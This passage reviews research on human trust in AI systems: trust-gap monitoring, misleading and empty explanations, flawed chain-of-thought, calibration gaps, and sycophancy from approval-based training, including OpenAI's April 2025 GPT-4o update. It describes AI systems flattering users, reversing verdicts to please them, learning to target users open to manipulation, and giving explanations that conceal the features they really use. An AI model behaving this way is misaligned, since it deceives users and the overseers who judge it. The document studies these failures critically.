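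CRiDiT turns this into two numbers between 0 and 1. The human trust score depends mostly on whether the person accepted the answer (about 85%) and only slightly on the ratings (about 15%). The machine score starts from the model's result on a general knowledge test and changes when the observer records an event, such as a planted flaw, and judges its severity. The difference is

gap = human trust score − machine score

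CRiDiT records over-trust if the gap is above a threshold and under-trust if it is below the negative of that threshold. The threshold was 0.06 for law, 0.07 for finance and 0.08 for hiring.

One session in the legal scenario went as follows:

| Step | What happened | Human | Machine | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Start | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer plants a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
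| 4 | Participant's ratings rise | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer plants another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant's response reaches the log | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

The largest gap, at step 5, is partly due to when CRiDiT updates the scores. It lowers the machine score when the observer plants the flaw, before the participant has seen the answer, and updates the human score only afterwards, so the participant could not have reacted by step 5. The participant apparently noticed the second flaw, and the human score fell one step later.

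Ding and colleagues found that, across all the sessions, the human score stayed the same after 16 of the 25 drops in the machine score. Participants may not have noticed the flaws, or may have thought them unimportant. The score could also have missed a change of mind, since it depends heavily on a yes-or-no decision. A fixed warning to verify the output had little effect, and the human score did not change on 21 of the 26 over-trust steps where the warning appeared alone.

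The size of a gap is much less informative than how it changes. All 15 sessions began in "under-trust" only because the machine score started at 0.925, the model's result on the knowledge test, which is weak evidence of its skill at employment law. CRiDiT classified trust as too high or too low on 103 of the 144 steps. Ding and colleagues set the strictest threshold for law so that the system would intervene most readily there, but it intervened least because the gaps in that scenario were smaller. As with Lee and See's graph, a person's ratings and a system's quality have no common unit, even when both are scored from 0 to 1.

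Even CRiDiT's apparent successes need careful interpretation. When it recorded over-trust, correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap between the human and machine scores all six times. But a correction counts as evidence in the machine's favour, so it automatically raised the machine score, and the human score also rose in three of the six cases. The system had improved, but the participants had not become more cautious. Participants could also see both scores throughout, which may have influenced their ratings. The opening questionnaire did not reverse-score its items on privacy and risk, so people who worried more about privacy started with higher trust scores.

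Ding and colleagues want the next version to detect faults automatically, so that the machine score no longer depends on an observer's opinion. They also suggest tasks in which people choose between options whose quality is independently known. If someone picks the worse option, researchers can tell from the log that the mistake was the person's, which they can't tell from a gap between two scores.

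## Experiments in which presentation raises trust but not accuracy

When users' trust in a live product rises, it is hard to know why, because the product, its users and its wording may all have changed at once. Researchers can isolate the effect of presentation with a fixed-accuracy test, in which two randomly assigned groups see the same answers, right and wrong, presented in different ways. If one group trusts the system more, the presentation is the reason, unless the difference is due to chance.

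Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions about tenancy law and gets 80 right. One group of tenants sees only the answers. A second group sees the same answers with links to relevant web pages, and a third sees them with links picked at random. If the third group trusts the chatbot more than the first, the presence of links has raised trust regardless of their relevance. If the second group trusts it more than the third, the content of the links also affects trust. The researcher should also record who opens the links, because only tenants who open a random link can discover that it doesn't support the answer.

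### Explanations that leave out the real reasons

Some of the first such experiments tested explanations of a system's decisions. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) built a classifier for bail decisions that used defendants' race and gender. They then explained it with a short list of if-then rules that imitated its decisions but left out race and gender, and instead used factors that experts consider relevant, such as earlier time in jail. Experts in law and criminal justice were 9.8 times more likely to trust the classifier when they saw this explanation than when they saw the classifier's actual rules.

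The false explanation can closely match the classifier's decisions because other facts about a person often reveal their race. For example, a classifier might mark as risky all 200 members of a minority, out of 1,000 defendants, and nobody else. If 190 of them live in one district, along with ten other defendants, the rule "everyone in this district is risky" disagrees with the classifier in only 20 cases. Its fidelity, the share of cases in which the explanation and the classifier agree, is 98%, so an auditor who checked only fidelity would approve the explanation.

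Lakkaraju and Bastani prove that even an explanation with perfect fidelity can mislead. They also give a condition under which a misleading explanation must exist:

L + 2R + A ≤ T

L is the error of the best unrestricted explanation. R is how often the best model without the forbidden features disagrees with the classifier. A is the extra error from explaining that model with acceptable rules only, and T is the largest error the user will tolerate. If L and R are each 2% and A is 1%, the left side is 7%, so someone who accepts explanations that are wrong up to 10% of the time can be deceived.

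If the figure of 9.8 is a ratio of percentages, at most about 10% of the experts who saw the real rules can have trusted the classifier, and this low baseline partly explains why the ratio is so large. The experiment also compared a misleading explanation with the real rules, so it doesn't show whether experts who saw no explanation would have trusted the classifier less than those who saw the misleading one.

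An explanation can raise trust even if it has almost no content. In an earlier psychology experiment, a researcher asked to jump the queue for a library photocopier. When she gave no reason, 60% of people let her, compared with 94% when she said she was in a rush and 93% when she said it was because she had to make copies. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) tested the same effect with a mock nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for a fictional mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. One group saw no explanations, one saw empty ones (the app needed her details "because they are necessary for the algorithm"), and one saw real ones about calories and nutrients.

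| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

With ten people in each group, the difference in salad choices could easily be chance, but the difference in stated trust is probably too large for that. The empty explanations also had some content. One promised that the recommended meal would give the best result, and the four people who chose salad after reading it said they wanted the best result for the mother. Still, Eiband and colleagues usefully recommend that other researchers compare a real explanation with an empty one as well as with none. Otherwise, researchers may credit the content of an explanation with an effect that any explanation would have had.

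Poor explanations can also lower trust. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) tested an image classification system. People underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to a human, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to guess whether songs had won or lost the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but did not reflect how it worked. Most participants leaned towards their own intuition, perhaps because they felt better able to judge a pop song than Eiband's participants felt to judge a diet plan.

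### Flawed reasoning and confident wording

Chatbots now often display a chain of thought, a series of written steps that lead to an answer. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested how readers judge these steps. They showed each of 800 American crowd workers one picture with a short description, an AI model's reasoning about it, and the model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound, but in the rest the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

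The workers then said whether the reasoning contained an error, how much they agreed with the verdict, and whether they would trust the system to make similar judgements. They gave the last two answers on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Step missing | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
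| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Readers noticed most contradictions and inventions, and trusted the system less when the reasoning contained them. But they overlooked about 60% of the missing steps, perhaps because some seemed too obvious to need stating. This matters in practice because missing steps were also the most common fault that Park and colleagues found in unaltered reasoning from six AI models. Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning, while those who reported an error gave an average of 1.99.

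Trust depended more on the verdict than on the reasoning. Half of the verdicts matched the consensus among the people who labelled the pictures, and half contradicted it. Sound reasoning for a verdict against the consensus received a trust rating of 1.97, while reasoning with an invented detail received 3.02 when the verdict matched the consensus. The low rating is understandable, because someone who thinks a verdict is wrong has good reason not to want more like it. The higher rating is harder to defend, because a system that invents facts may reach the wrong verdict next time.

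Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the reasoning by changing a few words, from "might" and "perhaps" to "definitely" and "without doubt". Confident wording lowered the share of people who reported an error from 47% to 40.5%, but the average trust rating was 2.70 with both neutral and confident wording. A fixed-accuracy test that measured only stated trust would therefore have shown no effect from confident wording, even though it seems to have made people less critical.

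The evidence for that second effect is imperfect because the percentages for tone seem to include people who saw sound reasoning. Those percentages average about 46%, well below the 58% of people who reported an error when there was one. Some of the drop under confident wording may therefore be fewer false alarms, where people reported errors in sound reasoning. However, the effect was strongest for missing steps, which suggests that people did overlook more real errors. The experiment also asked everyone about errors before asking about trust, and readers outside the experiment get no such prompt, so they may well notice fewer errors.

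The changes in tone barely affected the length of the reasoning, which differed by an average of 1.5 tokens (words or parts of words). This matters because wordiness itself inflated trust in earlier research cited by Park and colleagues. If researchers compare a short, hesitant answer with a long, confident one, they can't tell whether length or confidence affected trust.

### The calibration gap

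A trust rating of 2.70 out of 7 can't show whether people trust a system too much. An estimate of its accuracy can, because researchers can subtract the true accuracy from it:

calibration gap = perceived accuracy − actual accuracy

If a student thinks 85% of a chatbot's answers are right when only 70% are, the gap is 15 percentage points. A positive gap means she overestimates the chatbot, and a negative one means she underestimates it.

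The overall gap can hide large mistakes about particular answers. Suppose another student reads 100 answers and estimates how likely each is to be right:

| Answers | Number | Average estimate | Actually right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 50 | 90% | 60% | +30 |
| Clumsy | 50 | 50% | 80% | −30 |
| All | 100 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The student's overall gap is zero, but he would do better if he reversed his opinion of the two kinds of answer. Researchers detect this with the expected calibration error. They group answers by how confident the person was, take the absolute gap in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. For this student, the result is 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 30 = 30 points.

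*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) reports experiments that measured the calibration error of a model's confidence in its answers and of people's confidence in the same answers after they read the model's standard explanation. People's error was much larger, for several models and for both multiple-choice and short-answer questions. The paper calls this difference the "calibration gap". On the multiple-choice questions, people's errors were mostly overconfidence, and they often gave high ratings to answers that were much less reliable than they thought.

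The models were also overconfident on those questions, so their confidence scores were an imperfect guide. But the scores still gave some indication of which answers were doubtful, which the explanations did not convey. In principle, a chatbot could therefore help people judge its answers better even if its accuracy stayed the same.

### Asking users to correct mistakes

Many products ask users to point out mistakes, and the request may affect trust. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan tested this in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020). They showed 153 people 90 photographs in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. The researchers had drawn the boxes themselves, with mistakes in 18 photographs. Some participants only marked each photograph as right or wrong. Others also corrected the boxes and believed the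 system would learn from their corrections.

Participants who made corrections thought the system was less accurate and trusted it less than those who didn't, although everyone saw the same number of mistakes. The effects were fairly small, explaining about 4% of the variation in estimated accuracy and 5% in trust. The researchers also varied when the mistakes appeared, so that accuracy rose from 70% to 90% for some people, fell from 90% to 70% for others, and stayed at 80% for the rest. The timing made no detectable difference to trust.

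Correcting a mistake takes longer than noticing it, so people may have remembered the mistakes better. They may also have resented the extra work, or been disappointed if they had expected the system to learn.

The same researchers tried to separate these explanations in a later paper, *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026). They independently varied the corrections and the promise of learning, and kept accuracy at 80%. The promise made no detectable difference. The abstract reports that corrections lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but the paper's statistical tests found no significant effect on either, although the effect on perceived accuracy came very close to significance. The only clear effect was that people who made corrections were more likely to think the system had got worse.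 The experiment had only 107 participants and reused some of the 2020 data, so it neither refutes nor independently confirms the original finding.

In two further experiments, with 144 and 94 people, a system classified textbook passages as history or computer science and listed the five words that had influenced it most. Some participants could change this list. Their trust and estimates of accuracy did not differ detectably from those of the other participants.

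Perceived accuracy fell over the three rounds of photographs and rose over the three rounds of text, with or without corrections, although both systems were right 80% of the time throughout. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that a missed face is clearly a mistake, whereas the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion, so people may gradually come to agree with the system's choices. But only the text system explained its decisions, so the explanations could be responsible for the difference.

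All these experiments required people to give feedback, while most products make it optional. A company could test whether its feedback button affects trust by showing it to a random half of users and surveying both halves.

### Telling users about a model's limitations

In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) found some evidence that people trust a system more after learning about its weaknesses. They asked 418 people in the UK to judge an AI model's predictions about 15 skin lesions. For each lesion, people saw a score for the likelihood of melanoma, a score for the prediction's reliability, and a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the model.

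Each person first read one of five introductions. The shortest had no examples. Three others had examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The last had one of each and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same lesion could change the model's prediction a great deal.

People who read the warning rated their trust in the predictions at 73 out of 100 on average, compared with 67 for those who read the shortest introduction. The warning may not be the reason, because a third group saw the same two examples without the warning, and the difference between their ratings and the warned group's could be due to chance. On a general questionnaire about trust in the system, the warned group's advantage over those who read the shortest introduction was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for existing differences between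 people, such as their tendency to trust AI.

It is also unclear whether the higher ratings were better calibrated. In every group, including the one with the shortest introduction, the average trust rating was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy on the cases people had seen. Ventura and colleagues also calculated how far each person's ratings were from six measures of the model's performance. The group that read the warning differed significantly from the group with the shortest introduction on only three of the six.

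The set of 15 lesions a person saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. The five sets explained an average of 31% of the variation in the distance between trust and performance, while the introductions explained 3%. The sets would explain much of this variation even if nobody had noticed how good the predictions were, though Ventura and colleagues take the result as a sign that people did notice. If everyone gave every prediction a trust rating of 70, people whose set the model got 60% right would be 10 points away from its accuracy, and people whose set it got 90% right would be 20 points away. The sets would then explain all of the variation in distance and none of the variation in trust. In the study, they explained about 6% of the variation in trust, which is a fairer estimate of how much people noticed.

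Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases either. This isn't surprising, because the participants never found out which lesions were malignant. People using a skin-cancer app at home would be in much the same position unless they saw a doctor.

### When presentation helps people judge a system

A rise in trust without a rise in accuracy can improve calibration. If people think a system is right 60% of the time when it is right 80% of the time, a clear and honest description might raise their estimate to 78%, narrowing the calibration gap from −20 points to −2. The fixed-accuracy test shows only that the presentation changed people's trust. To judge whether the change was an improvement, researchers also need to know whether people's trust was too low beforehand.

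A better test uses two systems, one good and one bad. Here are some invented results for average trust out of 100:

| Presentation | System that is right 90% of the time | System that is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 75 | 70 |
| Answers with honest confidence scores | 85 | 60 |
| Answers in more confident wording | 85 | 80 |

The confidence scores and the confident wording each raise trust in the good system by 10 points, so they would look equally effective in a test with only that system. Testing the bad system too shows that only the scores help people tell the two systems apart, which Lee and See call resolution. The wording is trust manipulation because it raises trust in both systems equally.

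Some evidence suggests that explanations can help people match their trust to a system's accuracy. *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* cites work by Teso and Kersting in which explanations raised trust in accurate systems and lowered it in inaccurate ones. It also cites an experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues in which people judged a classifier's accuracy more precisely after they saw which features it had used. Lakkaraju and Bastani falsified this kind of information, so explanations in the same format can either inform people or deceive them.

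The results on chain-of-thought reasoning are partly encouraging, because people trusted the system less when they noticed a contradiction or an invented detail. But every participant saw some reasoning, so the study can't show whether people would have judged the system better or worse from its verdicts alone.

In the other experiments, trust mostly rose or fell without becoming better calibrated. The misleading bail explanation raised trust in a classifier that experts rejected once they saw how it worked. The nutrition app was a mock-up with no real accuracy, so the extra trust produced by its empty explanations had no basis. Meaningless explanations made people underestimate an image classifier. Correcting mistakes lowered trust whether the system was improving or getting worse. The warning about skin-cancer predictions is the hardest to classify because it gave people true and relevant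 information but did not clearly improve their judgement.

People can also learn about a system from its record. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) describes large randomised experiments on whether people's trust follows the accuracy developers state or the accuracy people observe. According to Honeycutt and colleagues, these experiments showed that observed accuracy can strongly influence trust. But when users don't find out which answers were right, as with the skin lesions, they have little besides the presentation on which to judge the system.

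A company can run the two-system test before it changes a product's wording. It could take 200 past answers that experts have marked, and put the 100 most accurate in one batch and a mix of right and wrong answers in another. It could then show each batch to new users in both the old and the new wording. If the new wording raises users' estimates of accuracy equally for both batches, it has made the product more convincing without helping people judge its accuracy.

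## Systems trained or tuned to win users' approval

A fixed-accuracy test changes only how the answers are presented. Training a system on its users' reactions can change the answers too. People tend to like answers that agree with them, so the system may learn sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy or useful criticism. This is trust manipulation if it makes people trust the system more.

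### How approval becomes a training target

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company updates the models in ChatGPT. It takes a model that has learned from a large body of text and trains it to imitate good answers written by people or other models. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the company adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

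A thumbs-up, or a choice between two answers, is an approval signal. Users can't rate every answer a model writes during training, so developers commonly train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the ratings. Any bias in the ratings then becomes part of the reward. Suppose people compare pairs of equally accurate answers and choose the one that agrees with them 55% of the time. In the standard method, the reward model learns to score the agreeable answer higher by

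ln(0.55 / 0.45) = 0.20

Training can turn that small difference into a strong habit. Developers usually penalise the model for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of the penalty, full training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by

e^(0.20 / β)

With a fairly weak penalty of 0.05, training multiplies the odds of the agreeable answer by about 55. A model that used to give the two answers equally often would then give the agreeable one about 98% of the time, even though raters only slightly preferred it.

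Raters also like accuracy, but they can reward it only when they recognise it. Wen and colleagues showed the consequences in 2024, when models they had trained on human ratings became more convincing without becoming more correct. The same year, Williams and colleagues found that models trained on user feedback learned to target users susceptible to manipulation. Such targeting would be hard to find by sampling conversations. If 3% of users are susceptible, a random sample of 20 users has a better than even chance of including none of them.

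Newer models differ widely in how readily they change their answers to match a user's preference. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Detecting Harmful AI Sycophancy*, asked 17 models whether various everyday choices were good or bad, and kept the topics on which a model gave the same verdict at least 80% of the time. They then asked again in a new conversation, in which the user expressed the opposite preference without giving an argument. The models reversed their verdict in 5% to 56% of responses, and the more capable models did so less often.

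Some of those reversals may be reasonable. If someone asks whether a hobby is good or bad and adds that they would like to try it, their preference is relevant to the answer. Jiang and colleagues found more reversals on relationships and consumer choices than on health or the environment, and suspect that models reverse their answers more often when a topic sounds personal. Still, the best models' low reversal rates suggest that developers can avoid much of this behaviour.

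### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's best-known failure of this kind was an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including better use of the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. It also added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

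OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals, but invented numbers show how a new signal can reverse what training favours. Suppose the reward is a weighted average of two scores, one for quality and one for approval:

| Answer to a user's business plan | Quality | Approval | Reward with weights of 80% and 20% | Reward with weights of 40% and 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest criticism | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
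| Flattery | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.78 |

Training makes honest criticism more likely with the first set of weights and flattery more likely with the second, even if nobody has decided that flattery is good.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual checks. Its offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of questions to test a model's behaviour and skills such as maths and coding, generally looked good. So did the A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they didn't specifically report sycophancy, partly because some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but its release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy.

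The company had to decide whether to launch the update when the numbers were favourable but a few people were uneasy. It went ahead because the users who had tried the update seemed to like it, and later called this "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that GPT‑4o was misbehaving. Late that night, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

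The A/B tests were poorly suited to detecting the problem because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward signal used. Flattery that earns a thumbs-up in training will probably earn one in the test too. The testers' unease was valuable because it did not come from those ratings.

OpenAI then changed its release rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch, and describe known limitations when it announces an update.

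This account comes from OpenAI itself and includes no figures for the ratings or the A/B tests. OpenAI calls its view of the causes an early assessment, so the thumbs-up signal may have mattered less than the combination of changes. OpenAI also did not report measuring trust. People can enjoy a chatbot's compliment without trusting it more, so the case shows that relying on users' approval misled the company, but not how much users' trust rose, if at all.

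### Advice that takes the user's side

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured trust as part of three experiments on advice about personal conflicts, with 2,405 American participants.

In the first experiment, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are in the wrong. The forum had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. Participants read an AI reply that either affirmed the person's actions or criticised them, in a friendly or machine-like style. In the second, 801 people read the machine-like replies, but half were told that a human had written them. In the third, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an AI in a live chat of eight turns.

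The table compares average ratings of the sycophantic and critical AIs. It lists performance trust and moral trust separately because the researchers used the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust.

| Rating | Imagined conflict (first experiment) | Own conflict (live chat) |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the responses | +9% | +9% |
| Performance trust | +6% | +8% |
| Moral trust | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using the AI again | +13% | +13% |
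| Belief that one was in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

The increases in trust and quality were modest. In the live chat, quality ratings were 9% higher, or about half a point on a seven-point scale. The effects on people's judgement of the conflict were larger, especially on their belief that they were right. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75% of people who used the critical AI apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the sycophantic one.

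The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the experiment had no neutral AI. According to the first version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers instructed the critical AI in the live chat to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some participants may have behaved well, and they had good reason to distrust an AI that condemned them. The experiment also can't show how much of the 25% difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure. Cheng and colleagues explain that a neutral comparison is difficult because people often interpreted supposedly neutral replies as approval.

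The harm to judgement is clearer for the imagined disputes, where people's views can be compared with the forum's independent verdict. That verdict is only the opinion of Reddit users, but the sycophantic reply moved people away from it and made the AI seem more competent.

The second experiment also showed that people can distrust an adviser and still be influenced by it. Participants rated a reply lower when they thought it came from an AI, and their moral trust was about 1.1 points lower than when they thought it came from a human. Yet flattery changed their view of the dispute by a similar amount in both cases.

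Later research has added the missing comparison groups. In one of the five studies in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), people talked every other day for three weeks to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, while a control group used no AI. The paper concludes that sycophantic AI makes dealing with other people feel harder and less rewarding over time. Users' ratings of a single conversation could not measure this effect.

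### A more accurate assistant that people trusted less

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, compared four personas of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini. The objective persona was instructed to prioritise accuracy, disagree when appropriate and remain respectful. The soft-sycophantic persona could mention problems, but only gently, and the hard-sycophantic persona put agreement ahead of accuracy. The baseline had no special instructions.

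The researchers first tested the personas without human participants. The personas were about equally accurate on ordinary knowledge questions, but they differed greatly in a second test, in which a simulated user kept challenging the model's answer and arguing for a different one. A third test measured how often each persona validated users who described personal situations or stated their views.

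| Persona | Accuracy without pressure | Accuracy under pressure | Responses that validated the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 53.0% | 81.9% | 50.1% |
| Baseline | 54.3% | 59.6% | 78.4% |
| Soft-sycophantic | 53.6% | 44.7% | 94.3% |
| Hard-sycophantic | 53.6% | 8.7% | 94.3% |

The first two columns come from different sets of questions, so the objective persona did not become more accurate under pressure. The pressure column shows how well each persona stuck to a correct answer.

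In the first user study, 200 people each talked with one persona about stricter moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. On average, they rated the objective persona 3.73 out of 5 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.26 for the baseline. The objective persona also scored lower than all three others for respect and satisfaction. But neither sycophantic persona scored detectably higher than the baseline on any of these ratings.

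In the second study, 198 people wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours, and revised each after feedback from their persona. The emails improved by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, and final quality did not differ detectably between personas. People with the objective persona added about eight more words than those with the soft-sycophantic one, so they did more work for no clear benefit. The emails may have been too easy to write for honest criticism to help much.

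The trust ratings were a poor guide to how the personas behaved under pressure. The objective persona held on to right answers best but earned less trust than the baseline, while the hard-sycophantic persona gave up nearly all of its right answers and was trusted about as much as the baseline. In Lee and See's terms, the ratings had poor resolution. The participants could hardly have known how the personas would behave, because they discussed matters of opinion and had no chance to see a persona give up a right answer. For the same reason, Naveed and Fain can't say whether people would still prefer the agreeable personas after seeing them make mistakes.

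### Why extra flattery may not win extra trust

The two papers seem to disagree about whether sycophancy raises trust, mainly because their baselines differ. Cheng's sycophantic AI endorsed people's actions about as often as leading commercial models do, so it resembles Naveed and Fain's baseline more than their sycophantic personas. In both papers, then, people trusted an ordinarily agreeable AI more than a more critical one. Only Naveed and Fain tested whether more flattery than usual raises trust further, and they found no sign that it does.

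The study could easily have missed a difference of a quarter of a point because each persona had only about 50 participants. The baseline's average of 4.26 out of 5 also left little room for improvement.

Another possibility is that people find heavy flattery suspicious. Yu and Rau (2026), in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, had about 1,000 people read about conflicts at work or in private life, with AI replies at five levels from critical to effusive. As the replies became more validating, trust and perceived competence rose and then fell. The conflicts were invented, though, and people may find flattery easier to spot when someone else is receiving it.

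In *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), 224 people used a model that either adapted to their opinions or kept to its own, and that was either complimentary or neutral. Adapting to people's opinions seemed authentic and raised trust when the model was neutral, but seemed less authentic and lowered trust when it was complimentary.

Cheng's first experiment suggests the same. Affirming the user raised moral trust by about 0.6 points when the AI's style was machine-like but hardly at all when it was friendly, although this difference only just reached statistical significance. Friendliness did not noticeably weaken affirmation's effect on people's belief that they were right, so a friendly, flattering AI may influence people without gaining much moral trust.

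| Comparison | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Critical AI → AI that affirms the user (Cheng and colleagues) | Rises |
| Objective persona → baseline (Naveed and Fain) | Rises |
| Baseline → sycophantic personas (Naveed and Fain) | No detectable change |
| Critical → effusive, in five levels (Yu and Rau) | Rises, then falls |
| Own opinions → user's opinions, neutral manner (*Be Friendly, Not Friends*) | Rises |
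| Own opinions → user's opinions, complimentary manner (*Be Friendly, Not Friends*) | Falls |

The results fit together if trust rises as an AI becomes less critical, levels off, and then drops once the flattery is obvious. But the studies used different models, tasks and scales, so nobody yet knows where the drop begins. It is also unclear whether critical AI loses trust because it disagrees or because of how it disagrees, since Naveed and Fain changed both at once. If the manner is the problem, developers could win back the lost trust with more tactful wording, without changing the content.

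### Warmth training

Making a model more tactful can also be risky. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbots' replies from real conversations with people rewritten in a warmer style, aiming to keep the content the same. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies.

The warm models had higher error rates than the originals on all four sets of test questions, with increases ranging from 4.9 percentage points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The average increase was 7.4 points, lower than the 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract. The increase was 11 points when the question included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France, and 11.9 points when the user said they were sad.

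General damage from the extra training is unlikely to explain the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one small model that did worse on the knowledge test. The researchers also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, concise style. Those models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Warmth is therefore the most likely cause, although the two styles may also differ in other ways.

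This training used no user ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues had predicted the result from how people write. People who want to seem kind often avoid contradicting others, so a model that learns to imitate warm language may also learn to avoid contradiction. Removing thumbs-up data from the reward would therefore not be enough to prevent sycophancy.

Instructing a model to be warm can raise its error rate, as training it to be warm can. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that such instructions raised the error rates of two models by up to 12 and 14 percentage points when users stated false beliefs, though less consistently than training did.

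The study did not measure whether people trusted the warm models more, but it does show a weakness in the fixed-accuracy test. A company that rewrites 200 stored answers in a friendlier tone can learn how the tone affects trust, but if it then trains a model to write that way, the new answers may also be less accurate. The company would have to test the trained model's accuracy separately, with questions from users who are upset or mistaken, because ordinary benchmarks could miss the change.

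### When users notice flattery

Some users notice sycophancy and trust the system less as a result. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from the second half of 2025. The most obvious clue was praise, such as calling an ordinary question "Beautiful" or "Perfect". Other people tested ChatGPT with something they already knew. One user proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT approved them all. People also compared its answers with those of other chatbots, or found that it contradicted itself when they reworded a question.

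Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma noticed the flattery but wanted affirmation and found it helpful. They might keep using a chatbot and rate it highly without believing its praise.

These posts can't show how often users miss sycophancy, because the researchers found them by searching for words related to it, and people who hadn't noticed it would rarely appear. Jiang and colleagues cite the study for their claim that users are unlikely to notice sycophancy, but this sample can't support a claim about users in general.

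Cheng's experiments provide better evidence. Participants often described the AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and Cheng and colleagues report that people who used the sycophantic AI did so about as often as those who used the critical one. Many people apparently mistook the AI's agreement for an impartial judgement in their favour.

A single answer may contain few clues that a model has changed its verdict to suit the user. Jiang's team trained software to detect such reversals. Given one answer in which the model had reversed its verdict and one in which it had held firm, the best program would identify the reversal about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The team had told the models not to mention the user's preference at the start of their answers, which made reversals harder to detect than they might be in ordinary use. But training on users' ratings could have a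 similar effect. If users mark down compliments but reward quiet agreement, the model may drop the compliments and keep agreeing.

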